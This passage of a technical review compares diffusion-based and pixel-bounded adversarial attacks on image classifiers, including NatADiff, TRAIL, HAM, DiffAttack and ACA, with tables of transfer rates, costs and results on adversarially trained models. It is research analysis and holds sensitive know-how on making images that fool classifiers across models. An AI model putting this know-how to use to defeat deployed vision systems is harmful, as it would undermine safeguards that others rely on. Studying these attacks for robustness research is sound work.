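Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to improve the balance between fooling the classifier and preserving the image. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds the target model's gradient at every diffusion step, much as AdvDiff does. It can also blend in a reference photograph, using a saliency map to mark the important parts. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* handles image preservation and attack strength in separate stages, because optimising them together makes generation unstable.

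*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the weights of the diffusion model itself for every image, using 100 iterations on a loss that rewards misclassification by the surrogate and penalises distance from the source photograph. To save memory, each iteration denoises to a random timestep without tracking gradients, estimates the finished image in one step and backpropagates only through that step. TRAIL then adds a little noise to the photograph, 8 steps out of 80, and uses the adapted model to remove it with further adversarial guidance. More noise makes the attack stronger but the image less like the original.

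Xue and colleagues give a useful argument for why a generative model should help transfer. A pixel-bounded attack that minimises

−log p(ỹ | x + δ) + λ‖δ‖

is equivalent to one that looks for the most probable image under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖δ‖). This prior favours small changes, but it has no preference for changes that look like anything. The surrogate alone then determines which features the perturbation contains. A generative model's prior favours features that occur in real images, and other classifiers are more likely to have learned those.

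However, TRAIL fine-tunes that prior on the surrogate's loss, which conflicts with the paper's argument and could build the surrogate's quirks into the generator. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL still averaged 75.1% on seven other classifiers, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack and 63.3% for ACA. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, its lead over DiffAttack shrank to about four points, and it did worse than DiffAttack on Swin-B.

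Wang, Wang and colleagues presented their hierarchical attack, HAM, at the AAAI conference in 2026. DiffAttack and ACA perturb a single latent code and then leave the denoising to run its course, so small errors can build up along the way. HAM inverts the photograph for 12 steps and perturbs the code at each step on the way back. At every step, it

- simulates the rest of the denoising to find how a change now would affect the surrogate's loss on the final image;
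- adds momentum to this gradient and removes the part that points along the predicted noise, which would interfere with denoising;
- changes the code, then resets the mean and variance of each channel to those of the clean photograph's code at the same step;
- denoises without a text prompt, since an ambiguous prompt could pull the picture away from the source.

The reset acts as a loose perturbation budget because it keeps the code's overall statistics close to those the diffusion network was trained on, without limiting individual values. HAM's images are closer to their sources than DiffAttack's, with an LPIPS distance of 0.197 compared with 0.237.

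The gain in transfer is less consistent. With ResNet-50 as the source model, HAM averages 66.6% on nine other models, compared with 63.9% for ACA and 60.4% for DiffAttack. With Inception-v3 as the source, it averages 56.1%, below ACA's 62.3%. HAM's main advantage over ACA is similar transfer with much smaller changes. In the ablation, prompt-free denoising improved image quality but not transfer. Projecting the gradient improved transfer, and so did momentum, as it does in pixel attacks. Neither the TRAIL paper nor the HAM paper compares its method with NatADiff.

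### Cost per image

Generated images take far longer to make than pixel perturbations. Collins and colleagues measured these average times.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 0.7 |
| NCF | 6.9 |
| AdvDiff, as reimplemented | 13.5 |
| DiffAttack | 14.2 |
| ACA | 96.8 |
| NatADiff | 103.1 |

On a slower graphics card, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured 18.7 seconds for NCF, 21.6 for HAM, 29.9 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA. The hardware explains much of the difference between the two sets of times, and the methods that appear in both sets rank in the same order.

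NatADiff needs much more computation per attempt than ten-step PGD. It uses 200 sampling steps and runs each step between t = 800 and t = 500 five times, which makes about 440 updates. Each update needs three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one for the true class and one for both classes. About 300 of the updates also need a gradient through the surrogate, the decoder and the diffusion network. Ten-step PGD needs ten gradients through the surrogate alone.

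At these rates, generating 2,000 images takes about 57 hours with NatADiff and ten minutes with PGD. An attacker with 103 seconds per image could instead run a pixel attack that averages over many transformations or several surrogates. Collins and colleagues compared NatADiff with only two pixel-bounded methods, PGD and AutoAttack, neither of which was designed for transfer.

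## Measured transfer between ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and vision transformers

Collins and colleagues presented NatADiff at ICLR 2026. In their main experiment, they made adversarial images with seven methods on three surrogates (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-H) and tested each set on the same nine classifiers. Seven of the nine are standard models: the three surrogates, ResNet-152, and three transformers smaller than ViT-H (Swin-B, DeiT and Max-ViT, which mixes convolution with attention).

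Each NatADiff run produced 2,000 images. NatADiff and AdvDiff generate images from noise, while the other five methods alter photographs from a set used in many attack papers. NatADiff and AdvDiff also ran in two versions, one targeting a random wrong class and the other targeting the class with the most similar name.

### Results by surrogate and victim

The table gives the victim's error rate in each direction between the three surrogates.

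| Attack | ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 → ViT-H | Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 → ViT-H | ViT-H → ResNet-50 | ViT-H → Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 7.6% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 11.8% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| AutoAttack | 13.3% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| NCF | 33.4% | 17.2% | 31.0% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
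| DiffAttack | 47.1% | 28.4% | 29.0% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| ACA | 53.3% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| AdvDiff, random class | 35.0% | 25.8% | 35.1% | 28.8% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| AdvDiff, similar class | 42.5% | 29.7% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 35.2% | 37.5% |
| NatADiff, random class | 60.1% | 36.8% | 53.4% | 35.4% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 68.3% | 45.3% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 66.8% | 67.0% |

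PGD and AutoAttack fool their own surrogates at least 96% of the time but have little effect on other models. In the table, PGD raises another model's error by at most 4.2 percentage points over its clean error, when images made on ResNet-50 are tested on Inception-v3. PGD images made on either convolutional network cause slightly fewer errors on ViT-H than unaltered photographs do. AutoAttack transfers best from ResNet-50 to its closest relative, ResNet-152, raising error from 2.9% to 10.0%.

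In every column, NatADiff with a similar class beats both pixel attacks by more than 30 points, and ACA is the next-best method.

The success rates of NCF and DiffAttack, which keep most of the source photograph, depend heavily on the surrogate. DiffAttack images made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-152 52.5% of the time and Max-ViT 44.6%, but those made on ViT-H fool no other standard model more than 25.0% of the time. ACA can redraw the whole scene, and its success rates hardly change with the surrogate. Its images fool ResNet-152 52.7% of the time when made on ResNet-50, 48.2% when made on Inception-v3 and 48.1% when made on ViT-H. Either ACA exploits weaknesses that all these models share, or many of the errors have little to do with the surrogate.

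### Transfer to and from ViT-H

Among the standard models, ViT-H is the hardest to fool with every attack that has no pixel budget. Collins and colleagues attribute this to its modern transformer architecture and its size. The architecture can't be the main reason, because the other transformers are much easier to fool. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff's similar-class images fool Max-ViT 64.1% of the time, Swin-B 65.2% and DeiT 67.0%, close to the 68.3% for Inception-v3. ViT-H is much larger than these models, and its published versions were also trained on far more images than ImageNet's 1,000-class set contains. Training data seems at least as likely an explanation as size, because training on extra photographs helped Orhan's ResNeXt so much on ImageNet-A, but this experiment can't separate the two.

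Of the nine classifiers, ViT-H makes the most errors on clean photographs and the fewest on generated images, including the AdvDiff images that seem to contain little more than a hidden perturbation for another model. ViT-H may therefore resist the attacks partly because it makes fewer errors on Stable Diffusion images, with or without an attack.

When ViT-H is the surrogate, the random-class version of NatADiff transfers better than the similar-class version, the reverse of the result with the other two surrogates. Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible defects in the random-class images, which make every classifier err more often. The rates of 65.7% to 73.5% on the other standard models are therefore poor evidence of transfer.

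The similar-class images from ViT-H have less of this problem, and they fool the other six standard models between 63.9% and 68.6% of the time. In the opposite direction, similar-class images from ResNet-50 fool ViT-H only 45.3% of the time. We might expect this asymmetry if most images that mislead a strong classifier also mislead weaker ones. However, Collins and colleagues also used twice as much classifier guidance (s) for ViT-H, which may explain some of the better transfer. For ViT-H, s started at 100 and rose by 50 after each failed attempt, reaching 300 by the fifth attempt. For similar-class images on ResNet-50, it started at 50 and rose by 25, reaching 150.

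### Pixel attacks designed for transfer

PGD and AutoAttack are weak baselines for transfer because neither is designed to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. When Chen and colleagues introduced DiffAttack, they compared it with stronger baselines, five pixel attacks designed for transfer. The table below subtracts their reported accuracies from 100 to give the average error on the ten models other than the surrogate. The average error on clean photographs is 10.6%. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, PI-FGSM spreads its changes over patches, and S²I-FGSM randomly alters the image's frequencies while computing gradients.

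| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | From ConvNeXt | From Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 50.2% | 39.4% | 59.9% | 46.3% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 42.0% | 26.8% | 55.4% | 48.5% |
| PI-FGSM | 49.5% | 41.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| S²I-FGSM | 59.1% | 32.2% | 79.5% | 58.9% |
| PerC-AL (no pixel budget) | 13.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 12.4% |
| NCF (no pixel budget) | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5% | 43.7% |
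| DiffAttack (no pixel budget) | 60.8% | 34.6% | 77.8% | 61.2% |

The best pixel-bounded attack transfers better than NCF from every surrogate, by about 8 to 33 points. DiffAttack beats S²I-FGSM by less than two points from ResNet-50 but loses to it from ConvNeXt. Even the plain momentum attack beats DiffAttack from Inception-v3. PerC-AL, which limits perceived colour difference instead of pixel change, barely transfers, so removing the pixel budget is not enough to make an attack transfer.

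These averages combine results that differ by type of victim. Images made on ResNet-50 with S²I-FGSM fool Inception-v3 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for DiffAttack. On ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, DiffAttack does better, at 51.2% compared with 36.1% for S²I-FGSM.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found an even larger difference when they tested HAM, their hierarchical diffusion attack. The error rates below are averages of their ResNet-50 results, calculated separately for convolutional networks (VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and transformers (ViT-B, Swin-B and two sizes of DeiT).

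| Attack from ResNet-50 | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| DIM | 76.7% | 24.5% |
| NCF | 59.2% | 32.5% |
| DiffAttack | 71.9% | 52.9% |
| ACA | 66.6% | 59.7% |
| HAM | 75.8% | 60.2% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DIM, a pixel attack from 2019, transfers slightly better than the best diffusion attack to other convolutional networks but less than half as well to transformers. The advantage of diffusion attacks over this kind of pixel attack is therefore almost entirely in transfer from convolutional networks to transformers.

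The advantage also depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3, DiffAttack loses nearly all of its lead over DIM, averaging 24.9% on the same four transformers compared with DIM's 24.2%. HAM still reaches 47.4% and ACA 58.3%.

Newer pixel attacks may have removed this advantage too. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS images made on ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled both Swin and a ViT more than 90% of the time. No diffusion attack in the papers discussed here reaches those rates on a standard transformer from the same surrogate. However, the benchmark used different trained models, and none of the diffusion papers tests OPS or a comparably strong pixel attack on its own models. A fair comparison would also have to consider how visible the changes are, since a 16/255 perturbation can leave obvious noise.

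Xue and colleagues compared TRAIL only with other attacks that have no pixel budget. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time, Inception-v3 78.0%, Swin-B 67.1% and ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, 48.4%. ACA did better on ViT-B/32, at 59.3%, but averaged about 12 points lower than TRAIL across all the victims. TRAIL's advantage is greatest on networks that resemble its surrogate, as one might expect, since its diffusion model is fine-tuned on ResNet-50's loss.

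Xue and colleagues also tested a large CLIP model. It misclassified 30.6% of the clean photographs, 38.1% of the NCF images, 55.9% of the DiffAttack images and 70.4% of the TRAIL images. Subtracting the clean error leaves 7.5 percentage points for NCF and about 40 for TRAIL.

### Differences between papers

The same attack can give quite different results in different papers, which makes it hard to rank NatADiff against TRAIL and HAM using their published rates. These are the error rates of Swin-B on images made with ResNet-50.

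| Paper | Clean | DiffAttack | ACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 4.5% | 42.4% | 49.3% |
| Xue and colleagues | 3.8% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 4.1% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

The clean errors are almost equal, so subtracting them doesn't explain the gaps of 10 to 14 points. Different ResNet-50 weights may explain part of the gaps. When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, DiffAttack's rates on Swin-B are 26.5% in the NatADiff paper and 25.4% in the HAM paper, so the attack itself seems to work similarly in both.

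Inception-v3's error on clean images is 7.6% in the NatADiff paper, 19.5% in the DiffAttack and HAM papers, and 19.9% in the TRAIL paper. Chen and colleagues shrink the photographs to 224×224, while Inception-v3 usually takes 299×299 inputs, and this mismatch probably accounts for much of the higher error in their tests. An error of 70% under attack can therefore be about 62 points above the clean error in one paper and 50 points above it in another, so a ten-point lead between papers is weak evidence that one attack is better.

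### The base rate for generated images

AdvDiff and NatADiff don't start from photographs, so the clean row is not a proper base rate for them. Collins and colleagues report no error rates for images generated without an attack, but their ablations suggest a rate of about 30%, and the transfer results support this.

The random-class AdvDiff images cause errors at almost the same rate whichever surrogate they are made on. ResNet-152 misclassifies 32.1% of those made on ResNet-50, 34.5% of those made on Inception-v3 and 33.4% of those made on ViT-H. Swin-B's error rate is similarly stable, between 30.8% and 34.0%. ResNet-152 does slightly better on the ResNet-50 images than on the other two sets, even though the two networks have the same basic design. It should do worst on them if many of these errors came from weaknesses of the surrogate.

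ResNet-50's own errors agree closely with this. It misclassifies 35.1% of the AdvDiff images made on Inception-v3 and 33.9% of those made on ViT-H. Defences reduce AdvDiff's white-box success on ResNet-50 to almost the same level, 35.2% when the classifier averages its predictions over transformed copies and 35.0% after DiffPure. So once a defence has disabled the hidden perturbation, ResNet-50 does about as badly on images made to attack it as on those made for other models. The same averaging changes the mean error of the other six standard models only from 31.1% to 30.3%. It appears to remove the attack on ResNet-50 and leave ordinary errors that all the models make.

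With weak classifier guidance (s = 20), transfer rates are similar for all three surrogates. On average, the other six standard models misclassify 31.7% of the images made to fool ResNet-50 and 28.3% of those made to fool either Inception-v3 or ViT-H. Across all nine classifiers and all three surrogates, error rates range from 24% to 46%, with the highest being Inception-v3's on images made to fool it. ViT-H misclassifies 30% of the images made to fool it, the same rate as Swin-B, so guidance this weak probably has little effect on ViT-H.

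Each of these runs has only 50 images, so a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Averaging over the victim models doesn't reduce the error much, because they all classify the same images. The agreement between the three runs and the much larger AdvDiff sets is more convincing than any single small run.

The base rate seems to depend on the classes. Collins and colleagues repeated the comparison on Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, with five generated images per breed. AdvDiff images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 and a ViT 16.8% to 19.5% of the time. If most of these are also ordinary errors, the base rate is well below the 30% for ImageNet. A breed name is less ambiguous than "crane", so Stable Diffusion may show the intended class more often. NatADiff's similar-class images fooled ResNet-152 37.3% of the time and the ViT 35.7% of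 the time, about 18 and 19 points more than the corresponding AdvDiff images.

For ImageNet, a base rate of 30% is more likely to be too high than too low. The AdvDiff images still contain a perturbation that may occasionally transfer, and the s = 20 images include the class-overlap guidance, which raised transfer by about five points in the ablation. Neither the perturbation nor the guidance is likely to correct many errors that the victim classifiers would otherwise make. NatADiff's repeated denoising could also change the base rate, perhaps lowering it by improving the images.

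### Excess error

The next table applies these base rates to the images made on ResNet-50. The first column is the mean error of the six other standard models on those images. For attacks that alter photographs, the base rate is the mean error of the same six models on clean images. For images generated from noise, it is an assumed 30%.

| Attack | Mean error | Base rate | Excess error | Share of otherwise correct images |
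|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.6% | 6.2% | 1.4 points | 1% |
| AutoAttack | 8.8% | 6.2% | 2.6 points | 3% |
| NCF | 30.1% | 6.2% | 24.0 points | 26% |
| DiffAttack | 42.3% | 6.2% | 36.1 points | 39% |
| ACA | 49.0% | 6.2% | 42.8 points | 46% |
| AdvDiff, random class | 31.1% | 30% (assumed) | 1.1 points | 2% |
| AdvDiff, similar class | 38.6% | 30% (assumed) | 8.6 points | 12% |
| NatADiff, random class | 50.0% | 30% (assumed) | 20.0 points | 29% |
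| NatADiff, similar class | 63.7% | 30% (assumed) | 33.7 points | 48% |

The last column is there because a high base rate leaves less room for an attack to add errors. At a base rate of 30%, the excess can't be more than 70 points. If a is the error on attacked images and b is the base rate, then

(a − b) / (1 − b)

is the share of images that the victim would have classified correctly without the attack but now gets wrong, assuming that the attack never corrects an error.

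NatADiff's lead over PGD and AutoAttack holds after this correction. Even if the base rate were 35%, its similar-class version would have an excess error of nearly 29 points, compared with less than 3 for either pixel attack. Its lead over ACA does not clearly hold, because ACA has the larger excess error, while NatADiff fools a slightly larger share of the images that the victim models would otherwise classify correctly.

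Switching from fooling rate to excess error changes the result most for AdvDiff. Its random-class images fool other classifiers about four times as often as PGD images do, but the two have about the same excess error. This fits the view that guidance from a standard classifier mostly hides a small perturbation in an otherwise ordinary generated picture.

Choosing a baseline for DiffAttack and ACA is less simple than it looks in the table, because both pass the photograph through a diffusion model and the reconstruction alone could cause errors. DiffPure, which also passes images through a diffusion model, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Other classifiers handle PGD images from ResNet-50 almost as well as clean photographs, but DiffPure raises the mean error of the six other standard models on those images from 7.6% to 21.5%.

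ACA's reconstruction works differently and is designed to preserve the photograph, so it may cause fewer errors than DiffPure. But if its unattacked reconstructions also had an error rate of 21.5%, ACA's excess error would fall from 42.8 to 27.5 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues' results also give some reason to suspect that the error rate on unattacked reconstructions is high. ViT-B misclassifies 57.3% to 61.1% of ACA images across four surrogates, compared with 23.8% to 60.4% of DiffAttack images. ACA may be finding features that mislead every classifier, but we'd also expect this stability if reconstruction caused many of the errors.

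Comparing each victim with its own base rate shows the effect of architecture more clearly. The rough base rate here is the victim's error on random-class AdvDiff images generated with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The following figures show how far each victim's error on NatADiff's similar-class images from the same surrogate exceeds that rate.

| Victim | Error on AdvDiff images | Error on NatADiff images | Difference |
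|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 32.1% | 72.1% | 40.0 points |
| Inception-v3 | 35.0% | 68.3% | 33.3 points |
| Max-ViT | 30.0% | 64.1% | 34.1 points |
| Swin-B | 30.8% | 65.2% | 34.4 points |
| DeiT | 32.8% | 67.0% | 34.2 points |
| ViT-H | 25.8% | 45.3% | 19.5 points |

Inception-v3 and the three smaller transformers have almost the same excess error, so a change of architecture hardly makes these images less effective. ResNet-152 has slightly more, possibly because it is closely related to the surrogate, and ViT-H has much less, even allowing for its lower base error rate. With random classes, the usual gap between convolutional networks and transformers partly returns, and the excess error is 24 to 25 points for ResNet-152 and Inception-v3, 15 to 20 for the smaller transformers and 11 for ViT-H.

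### Errors selected by repeated attempts

NatADiff makes up to five attempts at each image, with stronger guidance each time. Each retry is also another chance to generate an image that the surrogate would have misclassified anyway, so retrying is a mild form of adversarial filtration.

Such selection could matter a good deal for the similar-class version, since classifiers often confuse similar classes even without an attack. Suppose the surrogate gives 10% of unattacked images the label of the most similar class. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would get that label about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Other classifiers would misclassify many of the selected images too, because classifiers tend to share their errors. With a random target, such as "toilet paper" for a tiger, the surrogate would very rarely give the target label by accident.

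A small test of guidance strength, with 50 images, allows a rough estimate of how much the extra attempts add to transfer. ResNet-50 misclassified 96.9% of the images in the main run with random classes, which started at s = 50, but only 62% in the small test at s = 50. The paper lists the same settings for both, including five attempts. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference, so the small test probably ran without the extra attempts. The mean error of the other six standard models was 39.0% in that test and 50.0% in the main run, so the extra attempts may account for around 11 percentage points of transfer. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is small, and it includes the effects of both stronger guidance and selection.

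AdvDiff also had up to five attempts, but it probably needed fewer because a hidden perturbation is easy to find. Its images may therefore have gone through less selection than NatADiff's.

### The missing controls

A few more runs would settle much of this. The most useful would be an unguided run (s = 0 and μ = 0) with the same class prompts and repeated denoising. Generating 200 images at about 103 seconds each would take less than six hours, and probably much less without gradients through the surrogate. This sample would be enough to estimate a rate near 30% to within about six percentage points.

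A second run should keep the class-overlap guidance and turn off the classifier (s = 0 and μ = 0.2). The existing ablation of μ always keeps the classifier's gradient on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the second prompt. If the second run fooled the victim classifiers almost as often as the full method, most of the errors would come from the images Stable Diffusion generates when prompted with two classes at once. These images would still be useful for testing classifiers, but calling their success "transfer" would be misleading because no surrogate was used to make them.

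To measure the effect of selection, Collins and colleagues could generate up to five unguided images per class and keep one that the surrogate labels as the similar class. ACA and DiffAttack also need a control, in which the diffusion model reconstructs each photograph without adversarial changes. Running a recent pixel attack such as OPS on the same surrogates and victims would show how much of NatADiff's lead over PGD comes from using generated images and how much from PGD being a weak baseline.

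## Transfer to adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training trains a classifier to withstand pixel changes within a fixed budget, a limit that doesn't apply to images generated from scratch. Collins and colleagues attacked nine classifiers, including an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception network. NatADiff's similar-class images from ResNet-50 fooled these two 65.3% and 66.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% and 8.1% for PGD images from the same surrogate. The researchers conclude that adversarial training gives no meaningful protection against NatADiff.

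That is true of these two models, but the low PGD rates are not evidence that adversarial training protected them against pixel changes. Both were probably trained with an early, weak form of the defence.

### The two adversarially trained victims

The table compares the two models with the six standard models that did not serve as the surrogate. All the images come from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception | Mean of six standard models |
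|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 3.0% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 4.9% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| AutoAttack | 3.9% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| NCF | 28.2% | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| DiffAttack | 35.3% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ACA | 49.8% | 53.1% | 49.0% |
| AdvDiff, random class | 31.4% | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| NatADiff, random class | 55.3% | 58.9% | 50.0% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 65.3% | 66.8% | 63.7% |

PGD raises the error of the two adversarially trained models by only about two points and that of the standard models by 1.4. The attack fails to transfer even to the standard models, so adversarial training has nothing to block here.

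The generated images also affect adversarially trained and standard models about equally. NatADiff's similar-class images raise error above a rough base rate, the error on random-class AdvDiff images, by 33.9 points for the adversarially trained ResNet, 33.3 for the Inception network and 32.6 for the average standard model. Class-overlap guidance adds features of the wrong class to the images. When Collins and colleagues raised its weight μ from 0 to 0.5, error rose by 19 and 17 points on the two adversarially trained models and by about 20 on the standard ones. The adversarially trained ResNet resists NCF and DiffAttack slightly better than average, but so do some of the standard models.

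Collins and colleagues do not name the adversarially trained checkpoints they used, but they cite the 2018 report by Kurakin and many co-authors on a 2017 competition in adversarial attacks and defences. The timm library, a widely used collection of pretrained classifiers, gives the same citation for two models. One is an Inception-v3 trained with the single-step adversarial method of Kurakin and colleagues. The other is an Inception-ResNet-v2, a hybrid of the Inception and ResNet designs, trained with the ensemble method of Tramèr and colleagues, which also uses single-step perturbations.

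The results fit these two models well. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs considerably, often by more than ten percentage points on ImageNet. But the adversarially trained ResNet makes fewer errors on clean photographs than the standard ResNet-50 (3.0% compared with 5.3%), and the adversarially trained Inception makes fewer than the standard Inception-v3 (5.8% compared with 7.6%). The "ResNet" also behaves rather like an Inception network. NatADiff's similar-class images from Inception-v3 fool it 70.1% of the time, more often than they fool ResNet-50 (67.4%) or ResNet-152 (65.7%).

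Pixel attacks made on the standard Inception-v3 give another reason to doubt the defence. AutoAttack images from that surrogate raise the adversarially trained Inception's error from 5.8% to 12.8%, while no other victim's error rises by more than about two points. A model that is robust to small perturbations should not be the easiest to fool with them, even when the surrogate is a similar model.

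So the experiment probably tests models from 2016 and 2017 that were adversarially trained with single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues documented at the time that such models were weak against multi-step attacks. It is still unknown whether NatADiff transfers as well to a classifier adversarially trained with multi-step attacks.

### A stronger model and six attacks without a pixel budget

The best available evidence on stronger models comes from *SCOOTER* by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), a framework for measuring whether people notice adversarial edits. They attacked a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 after multi-step adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. It ranked as the most robust ResNet-50 at that budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such models.

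Their 2,966 photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and each shows exactly one ImageNet object. Within each class, they preferred the images that the adversarially trained model classified correctly with the highest confidence, so its base error rate on them is zero. This choice also makes the attacks harder, because confident predictions are usually harder to change.

Three of the six attacks, SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF, change only colours. SemanticAdv randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, up to 1,000 times, until the model misclassifies it. cAdv recolours selected regions with a network built for colourising photographs. The other three attacks, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP fine-tunes a diffusion model around the source photograph, then samples images that the victim model misclassifies but stay close to the original in meaning.

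Fazlija and colleagues also tested the successful images on four standard models. The table's second column gives the white-box success rate over all the photographs. The last four columns give each standard model's error on only the images that had fooled the adversarially trained model.

| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
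| None | 0% by selection | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| NCF | 92.2% | 34.4% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 47.4% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 38.8% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 73.4% | 65.2% | 63.7% | 69.6% |

Multi-step adversarial training seems to help against some of these attacks. DiffAttack succeeded 92.5% of the time and ACA 78.8% on the standard ResNet-50 in the NatADiff paper, compared with 45.2% and 42.8% on the adversarially trained model here. The easier photographs must explain part of the drop, and neither paper ran both models on the same images, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

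NCF's success rate instead rises from 74.8% on the standard ResNet-50 to 92.2% on the adversarially trained one, even though the photographs should have made the attack harder. One plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network depend less on fine patterns and more on broad ones, such as colour over large areas, which NCF can change freely. Confirming this would require a direct comparison on the same photographs.

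The transfer results give this explanation some support. Of the recoloured images that fool the adversarially trained ResNet-50, two thirds don't fool the standard ResNet-50 and more than 90% don't fool ViT-B. Fazlija and colleagues argue that differences in transfer reflect how strong each attack is, since SemanticAdv and AdvPP rarely fool the surrogate and rarely transfer. NCF doesn't fit that account, because it fools the surrogate far more often than any other attack, and three times as often as cAdv, yet its images fool ViT-B less often than cAdv's do.

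The comparison between ACA and NCF also depends on how transfer is counted. Among images that fooled the surrogate, ACA's transfer to the standard ResNet-50 about twice as often as NCF's. Multiplying by the white-box rates gives the share of all photographs that fool both ResNet-50s, which is about 31% for ACA and 32% for NCF. On ViT-B, 28% of ACA's photographs fool both the surrogate and ViT-B, compared with 8% of NCF's. Some of ACA's success may come from lost content, because its images often resemble their sources only vaguely.

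All of these images were generated against the adversarially trained model. Fazlija and colleagues tested transfer to that model from other models only once, with GA-DMI-FSA, a 2023 attack that doesn't use the target model. It optimises an image against several source models and stops once the image fools a separate group of validation models. Only 108 of the 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

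This is far below NatADiff's 65%, but the two rates are hardly comparable. GA-DMI-FSA makes its changes only as large as needed to fool its validation models, so the 3.6% mostly shows that those changes are too small to fool this victim. The photographs were also easy for this victim, which misclassified none of them before the attack, whereas classifiers in the NatADiff experiment misclassify roughly 30% of Stable Diffusion's pictures before any attack has an effect.

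### Perturbations made on adversarially trained models

Awad and colleagues studied adversarially trained models as both surrogates and victims. Besides their 36 adversarially trained networks, they used standard versions of the same architectures from TensorFlow's collection of pretrained models. They made adversarial images on four small networks (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and tested them on eight larger ones, using both the standard and adversarially trained versions of each network. They made the images by applying the MIG attack, with a budget of 16/255, to 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

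Awad and colleagues found that the victim models' accuracy under attack averaged 13.16% when both models in a pair had adversarial training, compared with 32.88% when neither did. Each figure is an average over 32 pairs. They describe this as a paradox, because adversarial training protects a model but also makes it a better attacker against other models.

Raw accuracy exaggerates part of the effect because the adversarially trained victims were less accurate even on the clean photographs, averaging 64.3% compared with 78.3% for the standard victims. The last two columns below correct for this difference.

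| Surrogate | Victim | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |

Whether adversarially trained victims are especially vulnerable to images made from one another depends on how the loss of accuracy is measured. Images from adversarially trained surrogates lower the accuracy of both kinds of victim by the same number of percentage points, but adversarially trained victims lose a larger share of the answers they got right before the attack.

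Switching from a standard to an adversarially trained surrogate raises the damage to adversarially trained victims from 16.2 to 51.2 points, but adds only 6.3 points for standard victims. An evaluation that attacks an adversarially trained model only with images from standard surrogates could therefore miss most of the model's vulnerability to transferred attacks.

The small average gain on standard victims also hides a pattern. In three of the four families, a standard surrogate does more damage to its larger relative than an adversarially trained one does:

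- DenseNet121 leaves DenseNet201 with 8.5% accuracy when the surrogate is standard and 12.0% when it is adversarially trained.
- EfficientNet-B0 leaves EfficientNet-B7 with 14.4% and 22.9%.
- ViT-Tiny leaves ViT-Base with 33.9% and 39.5%.

The MobileNets are the exception. The standard MobileNetV2 leaves MobileNetV3-Large with 21.3% accuracy, and the adversarially trained one leaves it with only 11.1%.

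Adversarially training the surrogate usually helps attacks transfer between different architectures, sometimes a great deal. The standard ViT-Base averages 52.4% accuracy on images from the three standard convolutional surrogates and 34.7% on images from the adversarially trained versions. This greatly narrows the gap between convolutional networks and transformers that makes plain pixel attacks transfer so badly.

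Even when all the models are adversarially trained, attacks still transfer less well between convolutional networks and vision transformers than from one convolutional network to another. Attacks crafted on convolutional surrogates leave convolutional victims with 9.0% accuracy on average, but leave ViT-Base with 19.3%. Attacks crafted on ViT-Tiny leave the convolutional victims with 23.8%.

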